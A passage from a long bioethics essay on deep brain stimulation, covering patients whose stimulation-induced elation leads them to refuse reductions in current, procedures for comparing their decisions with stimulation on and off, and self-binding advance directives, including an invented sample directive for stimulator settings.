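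Untreated depression can also distort a patient's choices. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes severely depressed people who sincerely want to get up, go to work and see their friends, but act on few or none of these wishes. The article concludes that DBS is more likely to increase such patients' autonomy than to threaten it. Two of its three authors have received money from companies that make the devices, but the observation about untreated depression doesn't depend on how well DBS works.

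Ordinary drug treatment raises the same problem. Suppose a woman recovers from depression on an antidepressant and agrees to keep taking it. The drug has helped produce both the mood in which she consents and her approval of that mood. If this made her consent void, her doctor would have to withdraw the drug and wait for her to become ill before asking again, which hardly anyone would accept. The capacity to make a decision differs from ownership of a wish, but it would be odd to accept the decisions of people on such drugs while holding that none of their wishes were their own.

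This reply refutes any rule that a wish does not count if treatment produced the mood behind it, but it does not show that all moods are equally good for making decisions. A jury may reasonably give less weight to a witness who was drunk, even though no witness is free of moods. Both patients' moods come from treatment, but the woman on the antidepressant would probably complain if it began to ruin her marriage, whereas an elated patient might not. They differ in whether harm would change their answer, and one can ask this without deciding which mood is the true one.

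Drugs of the same kind affect people's sense of self differently. Pugh and colleagues suggest that some patients on Prozac may feel alienated from their better mood if the drug doesn't also relieve their apathy and feelings of worthlessness, while other patients say it lets them find their true self. Talking therapy is less likely to cause such alienation, since patients can follow the reasons for the change.

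A test of authenticity would be as easy to abuse as a competence test that judges the content of a decision. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* points out that doctors can apply an authenticity test only after hearing what the patient has decided. Severe illness can also change a person's goals quickly and for good reasons. A clinician who doubts that a refusal is the patient's own therefore has reason to keep talking to the patient and to look for harm, but not a good reason to overrule a patient who has capacity.

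### Kraemer, Glannon and the missing testimony

In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer argues that the case of the Dutch patient who chose mania over immobility may show a conflict between autonomy and authenticity, both of which doctors should respect. By autonomy she means mental competence, which the patient had only with the stimulator off. But he may have felt authentic only with it on, and alienated from his life without it.

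Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, treats DBS as a trade-off between physical benefit and possible psychological harm. He describes the man in the Dutch case as giving up autonomy in return for movement. On this reading, the mania is a harm the man accepts in order to move, whereas for Kraemer it may be part of what he wants.

His doctors could have tested the two readings by asking him whether he would accept a treatment that restored his movement without the mania. Glannon's reading would have fit better if he had said yes without hesitation, and Kraemer's would have been supported if he had said that he would miss the person he was when manic.

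Richter criticises Kraemer for interpreting the case without the patient's testimony, which he thinks a claim about authenticity needs. Richter is right that the man's reported choice does not show how the man felt about himself. (Elsewhere in the article, Richter says Kraemer relies solely on one patient's testimony, which is hard to reconcile with this complaint.) But Kraemer presents her reading only as "at least a possibility". The Dutch case cannot confirm the conflict without the patient's testimony, but the lack of testimony does not rule such a conflict out.

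*Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), a reply to Kraemer, argues that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity. The conflict would then be between two requirements of autonomy. If Kraemer is right about how the man felt, he would have been competent but alienated with the stimulator off, and authentic but incompetent with it on, so he could not have made a fully autonomous choice in either state. His doctors still had to ask him at some point, and they had good reason to ask when he could understand his answer.

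Other patients have given differing accounts of how DBS affected their sense of self. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?* quotes one who spoke of "a second birth" and another who no longer felt like themselves, and notes that many patients show no noticeable change. *Becoming more oneself?* found that none of the OCD patients it interviewed felt alienated by the device. One compared it to an artificial hip that its owner forgets about. In an earlier study of 29 Parkinson's patients, three had difficulty accepting the implant, and one of them came to accept it after making an artwork from her chest X-ray.

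These interviews are mostly about having a device in the body, but a patient can forget the implant while it changes what they want. If a patient's wishes and their approval of those wishes have changed together, they may well feel no alienation, so not feeling alienated is weak evidence that the wishes are their own. Much of the debate rests on argument rather than patients' testimony. Of the 77 works in the 2025 review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews and similar texts, and only ten were interview studies.

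### A right to refuse and a claim to treatment

Even if the happy OCD patient's wish was her own, Schermer does not think Denys had to grant it. Respect for autonomy protects patients from unwanted intrusions, but it does not entitle them to whatever treatment they want. Otherwise the doctor would become a mere means of satisfying the patient's desires. Schermer also thinks doctors have some discretion over the limits of their profession, and that medicine should use its scarce skills where they matter most. She concludes that switching off the stimulation was probably justified.

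Her argument clearly covers a patient who asks for more current. It is much less convincing when a patient with capacity refuses a reduction. Changing the setting is an intervention in the patient's brain, so protection from unwanted intrusions supports the refusal. The argument from scarcity is also much weaker in this case, because leaving a setting alone takes less of a clinician's time than changing it.

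A contraceptive implant that the doctor now regrets inserting is a closer comparison for Denys's decision than a drug that isn't working, because a doctor can decline to renew a prescription without interfering with the patient's body. The doctor may advise the patient to have the implant removed, but may not remove it against the patient's will.

The refusal protects the patient only while the device can run without help. When the battery runs down, the patient has to ask for a new generator and for someone to program it, and Schermer's argument then applies. The doctor could decline to restore a setting that seems harmful, but Schermer accepts that doctors have a stronger duty to provide DBS for severe Parkinson's disease than for happiness. If the only setting that lets a patient walk also makes them elated, the doctor cannot prevent the elation without withholding the treatment.

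## Comparing the patient's decisions with stimulation on and off

If a clinician cannot tell how much a patient's refusal depends on stimulation, they can change the stimulation and ask again. Meier and D'Sa want this cross-check to be part of obtaining consent from people with stimulators. Most effects of DBS on the mind fade quickly once stimulation stops, whereas some psychiatric drugs have half-lives of several weeks and psychosurgery is mostly irreversible. They would extend the method to short-acting drugs such as methylphenidate, but not to electroconvulsive therapy, because its effects last too long after each session.

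### Asking the same question twice

The procedure for a patient with capacity has five steps:

1. The clinician explains the treatment options and asks for a decision with the device in its present state.
2. The clinician offers to switch the device to another state, usually from on to off.
3. If the patient agrees, they wait for the old effects to fade, or for the new stimulation to take effect.
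4. The clinician checks capacity again and asks for a decision about the same options.
5. The clinician compares the two answers.

If the answers match, Meier and D'Sa see no need for further investigation. If the patient lacked capacity at the start, switching the stimulation on or off is mainly an attempt to restore it. They also think doctors should warn patients that stimulation may influence later decisions, both before implantation and whenever they seek consent for another treatment.

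Meier and D'Sa imagine a patient, Ruth, who chose the simpler cancer operation with her stimulator on and the harder one with it off. They describe five ways to proceed.

Her surgeons could follow the answer she gives in her usual state, with the stimulator on. She will probably spend her recovery in that state, so she is more likely to stand by the decision. But if her doctors later reduce the current, she may wish she had chosen the harder operation when it is too late to have it.

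Clinics usually follow the patient's latest answer, which gives her the most time to think and take in new information. But her last consultation may fall on a day when medical tests require an unusual stimulation setting. Her surgeons would then be acting on an answer she gave in a state she has spent very little time in.

Following the patient's earliest answer would stop a doctor from asking again until she said what the doctor wanted to hear, and she would usually have given that answer in her ordinary state. But she would have had the least time to think about it, and the date of a first consultation is arbitrary. English law would also need a new mechanism to let an earlier decision override a later one.

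Another approach is to show Ruth her own reasons. The clinician records her explanation word for word in one state, switches the device, and asks her to decide and explain herself afresh before she sees what she said earlier. Meier and D'Sa expect this to give the most detailed picture, but it takes a lot of time. It also lets Ruth in one state judge her reasoning in the other, so to be fair, the clinician must switch the device back and let her review the second explanation too. If her decisions still differ, someone who knows her well could say which fits her life better, if she consents to involving them.

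Finally, her surgeons could redesign the options until she makes the same choice with stimulation on and off. They might, for example, offer more help during recovery from the harder operation. This is a good place to start because no one has to decide which of her answers to believe. But surgeons can offer only what is medically possible, and they could narrow the options so far that she is only approving a plan they have already made.

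Meier and D'Sa do not say whether the decision made with stimulation on or off should prevail, because that would require a theory of authenticity. They think it is more urgent to start comparing the two decisions. They did not test the procedure on patients.

### When the patient is judging the stimulation

Ruth is deciding about her bowel, and the stimulator only influences how she decides. A patient who refuses a reduction in stimulation, by contrast, is deciding which state to live in, with more stimulation or less, and has to decide while in one of those states. This difference changes how the five strategies work.

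Following the answer from the patient's usual state now favours the present setting, however harmful it is. The argument for doing so also fails: it assumes that the setting will stay the same, but the setting is what the patient is deciding. Following the latest answer gives too much power to whoever arranges the appointments, since the result may depend on whether the clinician asks last at the lower or the higher setting. Redesigning the options still works well, because moving the current to another electrode contact or adding a mood stabiliser might produce a treatment that the patient accepts in both states.

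The two states compared should also be the present setting and the proposed one. Refusing a small reduction is different from refusing to have the device switched off, and a patient may feel far worse with no stimulation than with slightly less. Meier and D'Sa mention changing the strength, frequency or width of the pulses to help a patient decide, but warn that this takes time.

| Answer at the present, higher setting | Answer at the proposed, lower setting | What the answers suggest |
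|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Go back up | A stable preference for the higher setting |
| Turn it down | Stay here | A stable preference for the lower setting |
| Keep it | Stay here | The patient prefers whichever setting is active |
| Turn it down | Go back up | The patient is dissatisfied with both |

The woman who kept giving up her dial and demanding it back came close to the last pattern. The third pattern is the most awkward for a clinician, because the patient is content at whichever setting the device is on and refuses to change it. The clinician can tell from the comparison that the preference depends on the device, but not which setting is better.

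Even two matching answers can mislead. Take the earlier patient with altered judgment, who says "keep it" about 90% of good settings and 85% of harmful ones, so that one answer raises the probability of a good setting only from 70% to 71%. Suppose the same patient judges soundly at the lower setting and asks to go back up 90% of the time if the higher setting is good, but only 20% of the time if it is harmful. If the answers are independent, the probability after both is

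(0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

Now suppose that tremor or misery at the lower setting makes the patient ask to go back up 70% of the time even if the higher setting is harmful. The probability falls to about 0.76, so the second interview adds very little. A patient can choose the higher setting in both interviews, out of elation at that setting and suffering at the lower one.

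A patient's answers with stimulation on and off may also differ by chance. Pagnier, Asaad and Frank (2024) found that subthalamic stimulation made patients' choices about effort and reward fast but inconsistent. If a patient has a 20% chance of giving an uncharacteristic answer each time, two answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) even if the device has no effect on the preference. A clinician can reduce the effect of chance by asking more than once in each state. Researchers already use repetition to test simpler judgments. In *Psychometric reliability of patient-reported visual analogue scales*, patients rated 18 contact settings in random order, in three rounds that followed 0, 10 or 30 minutes without stimulation. They had 15 seconds for each rating, but a decision about how to live needs longer.

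### How long to wait between interviews

If the effects of stimulation fade at a steady rate, the share that remains after a time t is

(1/2)^(t/h)

where h is the half-life. With a half-life of 20 minutes, about 12% of the effect remains after an hour. With a half-life of an hour, 50% remains, and the patient would be giving the second answer while still half under the influence of the first setting.

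Meier and D'Sa expect the waiting time to depend mainly on the position of the electrode and to differ only slightly between people. *Association of deep brain stimulation washout effects* (2013) is a reason for caution, because it found that the half-life of the slow part of washout varied significantly in Parkinson's patients with subthalamic stimulation, and that the effects lasted longer in those who had had the disease for less time. The study measured effects on movement, and effects on mood may wear off differently.

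A mood change caused by stimulation can reverse within one appointment. Coutinho and colleagues filmed a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease while they changed his stimulation settings and asked him to rate his mood (lower scores are better). He scored 51 at his usual setting. When they activated a deeper contact on the left side, his score fell to −4 and he became ecstatic, paced about and grabbed an examiner by the leg. Back at the usual setting, he was fairly calm and scored 46. A clinician could easily have also asked which setting he preferred. But at an earlier visit, lowering the stimulation strength had calmed him only in the clinic. At home he remained impulsive, and grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. Some current may still have been reaching the wrong place, since the problem ended after another neurologist changed the settings again.

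A brief comparison can also miss an effect that takes longer to appear. *The behavioral complications of pallidal stimulation* describes a patient with Parkinson's disease who had bouts of mania lasting several days during long-term stimulation of the globus pallidus, another deep brain structure. Researchers then scanned the patient's brain with stimulation off and with stimulation of the left side, the right side and both sides, and the patient did not become manic during any of the scans.

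In *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters*, de Koning, Figee and colleagues (2016) studied 15 patients with OCD who had used their stimulators for over a year. After a week without stimulation, the average depression score rose from 13.8 to 26.0 and the average anxiety score from 16.3 to 30.2, both from mild to severe. Patients rated their depression 48% lower half an hour after the researchers switched the devices back on, and 69% lower after six hours. They knew when the devices were on, so expectation may explain part of the improvement. The study also cannot show how soon mood worsened during the week off.

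One participant in that study switched the stimulator off every evening and on again every morning because this temporarily lifted their mood. A patient whose device has just been switched back on may therefore feel better than on an ordinary day of stimulation. The clinician should ask for the patient's decision with stimulation on either before switching the device off or well after switching it back on.

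### Why "off" is not the old self

Switching off the current does not return patients to their state before the operation. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that some OCD patients whose compulsions did not improve felt worse with the device off than they had before treatment, and that this did not seem to pass with time. The brain may also react against the loss of stimulation. *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* cites animal studies that found such a rebound after an hour, and clinical studies in which patients relapsed slowly over a week. An interview an hour after switching off the device might therefore reflect the rebound rather than the patient's settled view.

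Other effects can outlast stimulation. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* reports that one OCD patient had almost no symptoms at a routine check, when his psychiatrist found that the battery had been flat for a long time. If stimulation had changed him, switching the device on and off would no longer have revealed the change. The Brisbane patient's mania also continued for weeks without stimulation, although *Long‐Term Efficacy and Resting‐State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Changes* cites a patient whose hypomania disappeared once stimulation stopped. Meier and D'Sa accept that some changes may become permanent after long use, and they want doctors to tell patients that the chance to compare decisions with stimulation on and off may not last.

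Patients also remember the first interview, so someone who argued for a setting in the morning may defend it in the afternoon to stay consistent, or may recall how good it felt, as the man in Tübingen did when he asked for more current.

### Distress and danger during the test

Stopping stimulation can make patients too ill or too unhappy to give a useful answer. *Hot and Cold Cognitive Disturbances in Parkinson Patients Treated with DBS-STN* found that mood worsened when the device was off, mainly because patients felt less vigorous. In *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia*, a study of people with involuntary neck contractions, one patient got worse so abruptly that the researchers restarted the device within ten minutes.

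Severe physical reactions are uncommon. Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients*, examined the records of 210 people with stimulators. The battery ran out or shut down in 28 of them, and three of those 28 needed intensive care for a withdrawal syndrome that can include extreme rigidity, fever and difficulty swallowing. The study excluded planned switch-offs, so this rate does not measure the risk of a supervised test, in which the clinician can restore the current at once.

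Mood may recover slowly after the current is restored. In *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb*, van der Wal, Bergfeld and colleagues (2019) describe a patient with depression who relapsed and had suicidal thoughts after the battery ran out, and who took several months to recover fully with a new one. An afternoon without stimulation is much less drastic, but Meier and D'Sa still consider their method less suitable for psychiatric patients, who could suffer extreme distress or become dangerous to themselves or others. The method is therefore weakest for psychiatric patients, whose raised mood is also the hardest to interpret.

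Comparing two active settings may be safer than comparing stimulation on and off, because no patient goes without stimulation. *Deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder* compared two stimulation sites in patients with depression and recorded which they preferred. At the last follow-up, all but one patient preferred the same site. A clinician could ask patients for such a preference during stimulation at each site.

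### The Brisbane patient's early refusal

A cross-check might have helped during the Brisbane patient's first nine months, when he feared that an adjustment would bring back his depression. His clinicians had first stimulated the right side through one contact, then switched to another that improved his movement more. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports their later modelling, in which current from the first contact covered about 14% of the limbic part of the subthalamic nucleus, compared with 85% from the second.

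The clinicians could have offered him a few days of stimulation at the original contact. If his mood had stayed good, he would have learned that changing the setting need not bring back his depression. This was a real possibility, because he said his mood had lifted as soon as stimulation began, perhaps before they changed the contact. If he had become depressed, he and his wife would have had better evidence for refusing. But the clinicians did not have the model at the time, and his movement might have worsened.

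They would have learned less by switching the device off completely. He could not tolerate Parkinson's drugs as a substitute, and his last depression had come during the illness. If he had felt miserable without stimulation, nobody could have known whether he was missing the lift in mood or reacting to his stiffness and tremor. He would probably have asked to have the stimulation turned back on in either case.

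The test would also not have predicted his mania, which followed the activation of a second contact. His mental state did not change immediately, so a comparison on the same day would have found nothing. A second interview a week later might have detected the change, but by then he was refusing to come to the clinic. When his clinicians finally switched the stimulator off, the mania continued, so they still could not ask him for a decision unaffected by it.

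### Refusing the second interview

Meier and D'Sa accept that a patient with capacity may refuse the cross-check, even if the clinician suspects a supra-threshold effect. If the test were compulsory, the clinician would have to override a refusal in order to find out whether it deserved respect.

Ruth's doctors can follow this rule easily, because she has no obvious reason to avoid a second conversation about her cancer. But testing an elated patient who refuses a reduction in stimulation means temporarily reducing it. A patient who dreads losing the mood has the same reason to refuse the test as to refuse the reduction.

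The people who accept the test may therefore be the ones who least need it. Suppose that 100 patients refuse a reduction in stimulation, and that stimulation caused 20 of those refusals. If a quarter of those 20 patients accept the test and three-quarters of the other 80 do, the clinic tests 65 people, only five of whom refused because of stimulation. It would miss the other 15 and might conclude that stimulation rarely causes refusals.

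A clinician can make the test less frightening by proposing a small reduction in current for a few hours and promising to restore the old setting afterwards. But if the patient, while competent at the lower setting, asks to stay there, the clinician cannot turn the current back up against the patient's will. The clinician might consider that change of mind the best possible result, but the elated patient may see the prospect of never wanting the old setting back as the main danger of the test.

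If a patient refuses even that afternoon, the clinician has only the answer the patient gave under the disputed setting. Meier and D'Sa's procedure includes no way to get a second answer.

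## Advance agreements that let clinicians override a later refusal

If an elated patient refuses both a reduction in stimulation and a second interview at a lower setting, the clinician may still have an answer the patient gave before the elation began. Some people with recurring mental illness prepare for such conflicts by agreeing that others may later treat them against their will. This agreement is usually called a Ulysses contract, after the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*, who wanted to hear the Sirens without following their song to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release.

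### What a self-binding directive adds

In a psychiatric advance directive, people set out how they want to be treated in a future mental health crisis. A self-binding directive adds a clause in which the writer consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment under conditions they specify, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023). Patients with capacity can revoke an ordinary directive, but *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) describes the self-binding kind as one that the patient cannot revoke in the circumstances it covers.

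Ethicists disagree about whether an advance agreement can override a refusal made while the patient still has capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes the usual contract as one that others enforce while the patient is most likely legally competent. Gergel and Owen (2015) reject such enforcement in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, arguing that anyone with capacity must remain free to change their mind.

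Their example is P, a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode, he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. P's family recognise the early signs and report them, but by then he is refusing treatment and still seems in control. Doctors therefore usually decide that he does not qualify for compulsory treatment. For three years, whenever he has been well, he has asked the doctors to detain him sooner. He hates compulsory treatment but thinks the alternative is worse.

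### A directive that waits until capacity is lost

Gergel and Owen propose the following procedure:

1. While well and under no pressure, the patient writes the directive with a clinician who recommends the treatment in it. Both rely on what happened in earlier episodes.
2. The patient lists the behaviour that usually marks the start of an episode, and can specify how many of these signs must appear.
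3. When the signs appear, the clinical team offers the agreed treatment. If the patient refuses, assessors immediately test the patient's capacity, using the information in the directive.
4. If the patient lacks capacity, clinicians impose the agreed treatment unless new clinical information counts against it. A tribunal or court oversees them.
5. The patient can also suggest how long treatment should last and how to recognise recovery, but these suggestions do not bind anyone.
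6. Whenever the patient has capacity, they can change or revoke the directive.

The list of signs is most useful in the third step. An assessor who had never met P might see nothing wrong with a man who wants to travel and talk about philosophy. The assessor would learn from the directive that P himself regards these interests as early signs of mania. But assessors might treat the signs as proof of incapacity, and then the capacity test would no longer protect anyone.

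Gergel and Owen contrast their model with Dutch practice at the time, in which the signs alone seemed to be enough for compulsory treatment. They cite a directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending and inviting people to dinner, which people also do when they are well.

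A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each of the eight signs has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, independently of the others. The chance of seeing at least two is

1 − 0.95⁸ − 8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.057,

or about three false alarms a year. Under the Dutch directive, any of them could lead to six weeks in hospital. Under Gergel and Owen's model, each would lead to an offer of treatment and, if the woman refused, a capacity assessment that she should pass. Requiring three signs would reduce the false alarms to about one every three years, but it would also delay the response to a real episode.

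Waiting for incapacity also has a drawback. The man in Brisbane would probably have passed a capacity test during his first nine months of mild elation, so a directive of this kind would not have let clinicians change his setting until he became manic.

A directive that applied even while the patient was competent could have let clinicians act sooner, when a small adjustment might have been enough. But he had sensible reasons for keeping the device setting, and clinicians would have had to override them because of a form he had signed earlier. English law would not allow such a directive.

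### Do people with bipolar disorder want these directives?

The best evidence on what patients think comes from an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list of 20,134 people in 2017. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* that 719 of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against it.

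The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 respondents. Of these, 463 (82%) were in favour, and 411 of the supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Of the 65 opponents, 26 said their thinking was still valid during illness, and 33 raised practical problems with writing or using a directive. Support was higher in this group than among all respondents partly because only 31% of undecided respondents gave usable reasons, compared with 64% of supporters.

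Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers as well as patients. The question also began by saying that some people thought the idea was good. It asked whether others should respect a plan that the person no longer agreed with during an episode of illness, but did not mention capacity or compulsory treatment, so respondents may have had different arrangements in mind. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) cites 69% from the same survey, so the exact level of support is uncertain. But about a third of those who gave reasons had been detained under mental health law, so it's hard to argue that these respondents did not know what they were asking for.

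The survey also bears on a human rights dispute. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish involuntary treatment and rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity. Gergel and colleagues reply that many of the people whose rights are at stake want the option of involuntary treatment. A majority cannot consent on behalf of people who object, but signing a directive would be voluntary.

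van Melle and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands: seven patients who had self-binding directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. They mostly thought that the benefits outweighed the risks. Some said that a directive could make compulsion unnecessary, because reminding patients of what they had written might persuade them to accept help. Others described failures. One patient's sister reported early signs, but staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right. In another case, staff on a ward learned of a patient's directive only a week after she was admitted, so she did not get the immediate medication she had asked for.

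All seven patients had chosen to write a directive, so their approval is unsurprising. In Germany, where no law provides for these directives, Potthoff and colleagues interviewed six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals about the idea, and held a group discussion with five researchers. Patients and relatives mostly saw early admission, even when involuntary, as help, but were more critical of early forced medication. Changing a stimulator's setting acts directly on the brain, as medication does, so support for early admission may not carry over to it.

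Scholten and colleagues compared findings from the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. People in all three countries worried more about practical problems than about whether an earlier self may bind a later one. The comparison offers less independent support than it seems to, because members of the research teams wrote it together from their own studies.

### Dutch and English law

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. Patients' organisations had asked for it because doctors could compel treatment only when there was immediate danger. Under the version in force since 2020, as Scholten and colleagues describe it, people aged 16 or over can write a directive with the professional who treats them. An independent physician must confirm their capacity. The directive must state when involuntary treatment should begin, what it should consist of, how long it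 may last and when it must end.

Few people use the law. Van Melle and colleagues give no figure but call the number of completed directives very low, and they struggled to find even seven patients to interview. Many professionals have never heard of the directives, and writing one takes time. Getting legal approval to act on one can take more than four weeks, but a crisis can develop within days. Some of the researchers have proposed that a trusted person and the psychiatrist apply together, and that a judge hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

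England and Wales have no law that makes a self-binding directive enforceable. Patients can ask in writing, in advance, to be assessed under the Mental Health Act 1983 if certain signs appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker then decide whether admission is necessary, and they can take the request into account.

The *Mental Health Act 2025* will introduce advance choice documents, in which people with capacity record their decisions, wishes or feelings in case they later lose it. They cover matters connected with admission, detention or in-patient treatment for mental disorder. NHS bodies will have to offer information and help people write them, but this part of the Act does not authorise anyone to treat a patient who objects. An advance choice document would not cover a change in stimulation at an outpatient clinic, though it might cover a decision about the stimulator of someone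 detained on a ward, as the Brisbane patient was.

The Act received royal assent on 18 December 2025, according to *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*, a notice on a mental health law forum. The part on advance choice documents was not in force in May 2026. In an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026), a minister said the priority for 2026 was updating the Code of Practice. NHS Providers expects the first significant reforms to begin in 2028 and the whole process to take about a decade.

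People with stimulators may also be able to use advance refusals of treatment. English law already recognises these, and they apply once the patient loses capacity, although mental health law can override them. Gergel and Owen think they are of little use to P, because he wants more treatment. A patient who fears elation from DBS wants less, and could write, "If I lose capacity, I refuse stimulation above 3 volts." It is unclear whether a court would accept a refusal that applies only above a certain voltage. Even if it did, the refusal would not allow anyone to bring the patient to the clinic.

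### A sample directive for stimulation settings

None of these studies involved people with brain stimulators, and nobody seems to have tested a self-binding directive for DBS yet. The invented example below is for the imagined Parkinson's patient who has started to gamble, and it assumes the stimulator is currently set to 3.6 volts.

| Part | The patient's instructions |
|---|---|
| Early signs | "I sleep less than five hours for three nights and don't feel tired. I bet every day. I talk over people and get angry if they mind. I give money to people I hardly know. I say that I was never ill." |
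| When to act | "Any three of these in one week." |
| Who may report them | "My wife, my brother or my DBS nurse. All they can get me is an appointment within two days." |
| First step | "Show me this page and offer me another contact or less current." |
| If I refuse | "Have two doctors check whether I can make this decision. If I can, leave the setting alone." |
| How far to go | "Try a higher contact first. Otherwise, go down by 0.2 volts at a time, and never below 2.6 volts, where I can still walk to the bathroom." |
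| How long | "Seven days at most. Check every day whether I can decide again." |
| How it ends | "Once I can decide, I choose the setting, even if I choose the old one. Restore it at once if I choke or can't stand up." |

The signs should be in the patient's own words, because a relative will recognise "talks over people" more easily than "pressured speech". They should also be unusual for this patient. Parkinson's disease often disturbs sleep, so a short night would be a poor sign on its own, and not feeling tired afterwards is a better one.

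Relatives can report the signs but cannot change the setting. One of the German professionals feared that a relative would produce the directive during a family quarrel and say that it now applied. In the sample, such a relative could get the patient an unwanted appointment but nothing worse, as long as the doctors assess capacity independently.

The lower limit on stimulation needs the most thought, because it can determine whether a patient keeps movement or judgment. No setting gave Leentjens's Dutch patient both, so a directive could have restored his judgment only if its limit was low enough to confine him to bed. Patients whose disease is progressing should say which they would rather lose, and should review the limit whenever their settings change.

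### Quick to reverse, if the patient can be reached

Gergel and Owen report that patients admitted for mania usually regain capacity after about a month, so overriding a refusal may mean weeks of compulsory treatment. The effects of stimulation often wear off within hours. Clinicians can also lower stimulation in steps and stop as soon as the patient can decide again, with more precision than a drug allows. The patient may then regain the right to refuse on the same day.

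That right includes asking for the old setting back. If the patient returns to it and loses capacity again, the directive would apply again, and this could repeat indefinitely. A clinician should therefore use the first recovery to ask whether the patient wants to keep, change or revoke the directive. A patient who competently prefers mania to immobility, as Leentjens's patient did, should not have to defend that choice every few weeks.

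Reducing the current can also bring back tremor and stiffness almost at once, and a patient who can barely move is less able to protest or leave. Clinicians could mistake the lack of protest for acceptance. The sample agreement therefore sets a minimum current and requires clinicians to restore the old setting if the patient chokes or cannot stand.

Gradual reduction also takes time. Going from 3.6 to 2.6 volts in steps of 0.2 requires five changes. If the clinic waits a day after each change to observe its effect, the reduction takes five of the seven days and requires five visits from an unwilling patient. Patients with their own controllers could undo each step at home, like the 73-year-old who turned his stimulation back up. The directive would have to let the clinic lower the controller's upper limit while leaving patients free to turn the stimulation down or off.

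None of this helps if the patient stays away from the clinic. When the Brisbane patient refused to come in, a directive could have prompted an earlier psychiatric assessment, but only mental health law could have authorised anyone to detain him. Some clinics might be able to change settings remotely, but doing so without warning would be dangerous because the patient might be driving. The Brisbane patient's mania also continued for weeks after the stimulation ended. A directive for a stimulator should therefore say what the patient wants if lowering the current does not work, including which hospital and which drugs.

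### Signing without knowing what elation is like

Before implant surgery, patients have never experienced the state they are guarding against, so they may imagine elation as more frightening or more pleasant than it will be. P, by contrast, has been manic many times, and Gergel and Owen require a directive to rest on clear experience of earlier episodes.

The simplest reply is to have patients wait until after a first episode to write the directive, when they know what harm it did and what they liked about it. Some also feel a brief lift in mood while a clinician tests the electrode contacts, and a recording of it could help them decide what to write. But waiting leaves patients unprotected during the first episode, which may do the most damage. A reasonable compromise is for patients to write a provisional directive before surgery that allows only a prompt assessment and a small reduction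 in stimulation, then a fuller one after they have lived with the device.

However, patients do not always gain insight from experience. Neither the Brisbane patient nor the man who bought a sports car blamed the stimulation, so neither had a reason to sign an advance agreement. Most of the support in the British survey came from people who agreed that illness had distorted their thinking, so it does not reliably indicate how many patients with stimulators would write a directive. Those who did would probably be patients who already listened to warnings.

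### When the stimulated state becomes normal

The later self may also have good values of its own. A cautious person might agree to be bound, then become more generous and sociable under stimulation and be glad of the change. Gergel and Owen answer this objection for bipolar disorder by appealing to the values that last. The patient's manic values come and go, while the values he holds when well return after each episode. The philosopher Davis, whose view they find close to their own, similarly gives priority to the wishes that dominate over the course of a person's life.

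With DBS, this argument can support the opposite conclusion. A manic episode ends after a few months, but a stimulator may run day and night for ten years. The patient's wishes under stimulation may then be the ones that last longest, and those from before the operation may belong to a period the patient barely remembers. Whether the patient's approval has to come before or after such a change depends on one's account of authenticity.

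For both conditions, a directive should suspend a person's later decision only while that person lacks capacity. Someone who is now more generous but can still weigh the risks may revoke it. Directives should also expire, perhaps after a year, since people in the Dutch interviews worried that old ones would no longer match what patients wanted. Before renewing a directive, a clinician should make sure that the patient is neither elated nor in such a low mood that every future pleasure looks dangerous.

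### Pressure to sign

Most of the people interviewed in the three countries worried that patients might be pressured to sign, but did not share the philosophers' worries about earlier and later selves. Patients with stimulators are especially vulnerable to such pressure because they depend on one clinic for programming and new batteries. If a surgeon says the operation will be easier to approve with a signed directive, a patient who can hardly walk is unlikely to argue. A clinic should therefore never make surgery or later care conditional on signing.

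Scholten and colleagues suggest including a trusted person or a neutral party, such as a peer support worker. A psychologist in the Dutch study described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner and clinicians could each watch for undue influence by the other. Gergel and Owen are more wary of giving relatives a formal role in writing or enforcing a directive. Relatives can apply pressure too, and a manic patient may turn on them, as the Brisbane patient did. For DBS, it seems best to let relatives help describe and report the signs, and to have a physician from outside the clinic confirm that the patient understands the directive and wants it.

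### Milder ways to bind oneself

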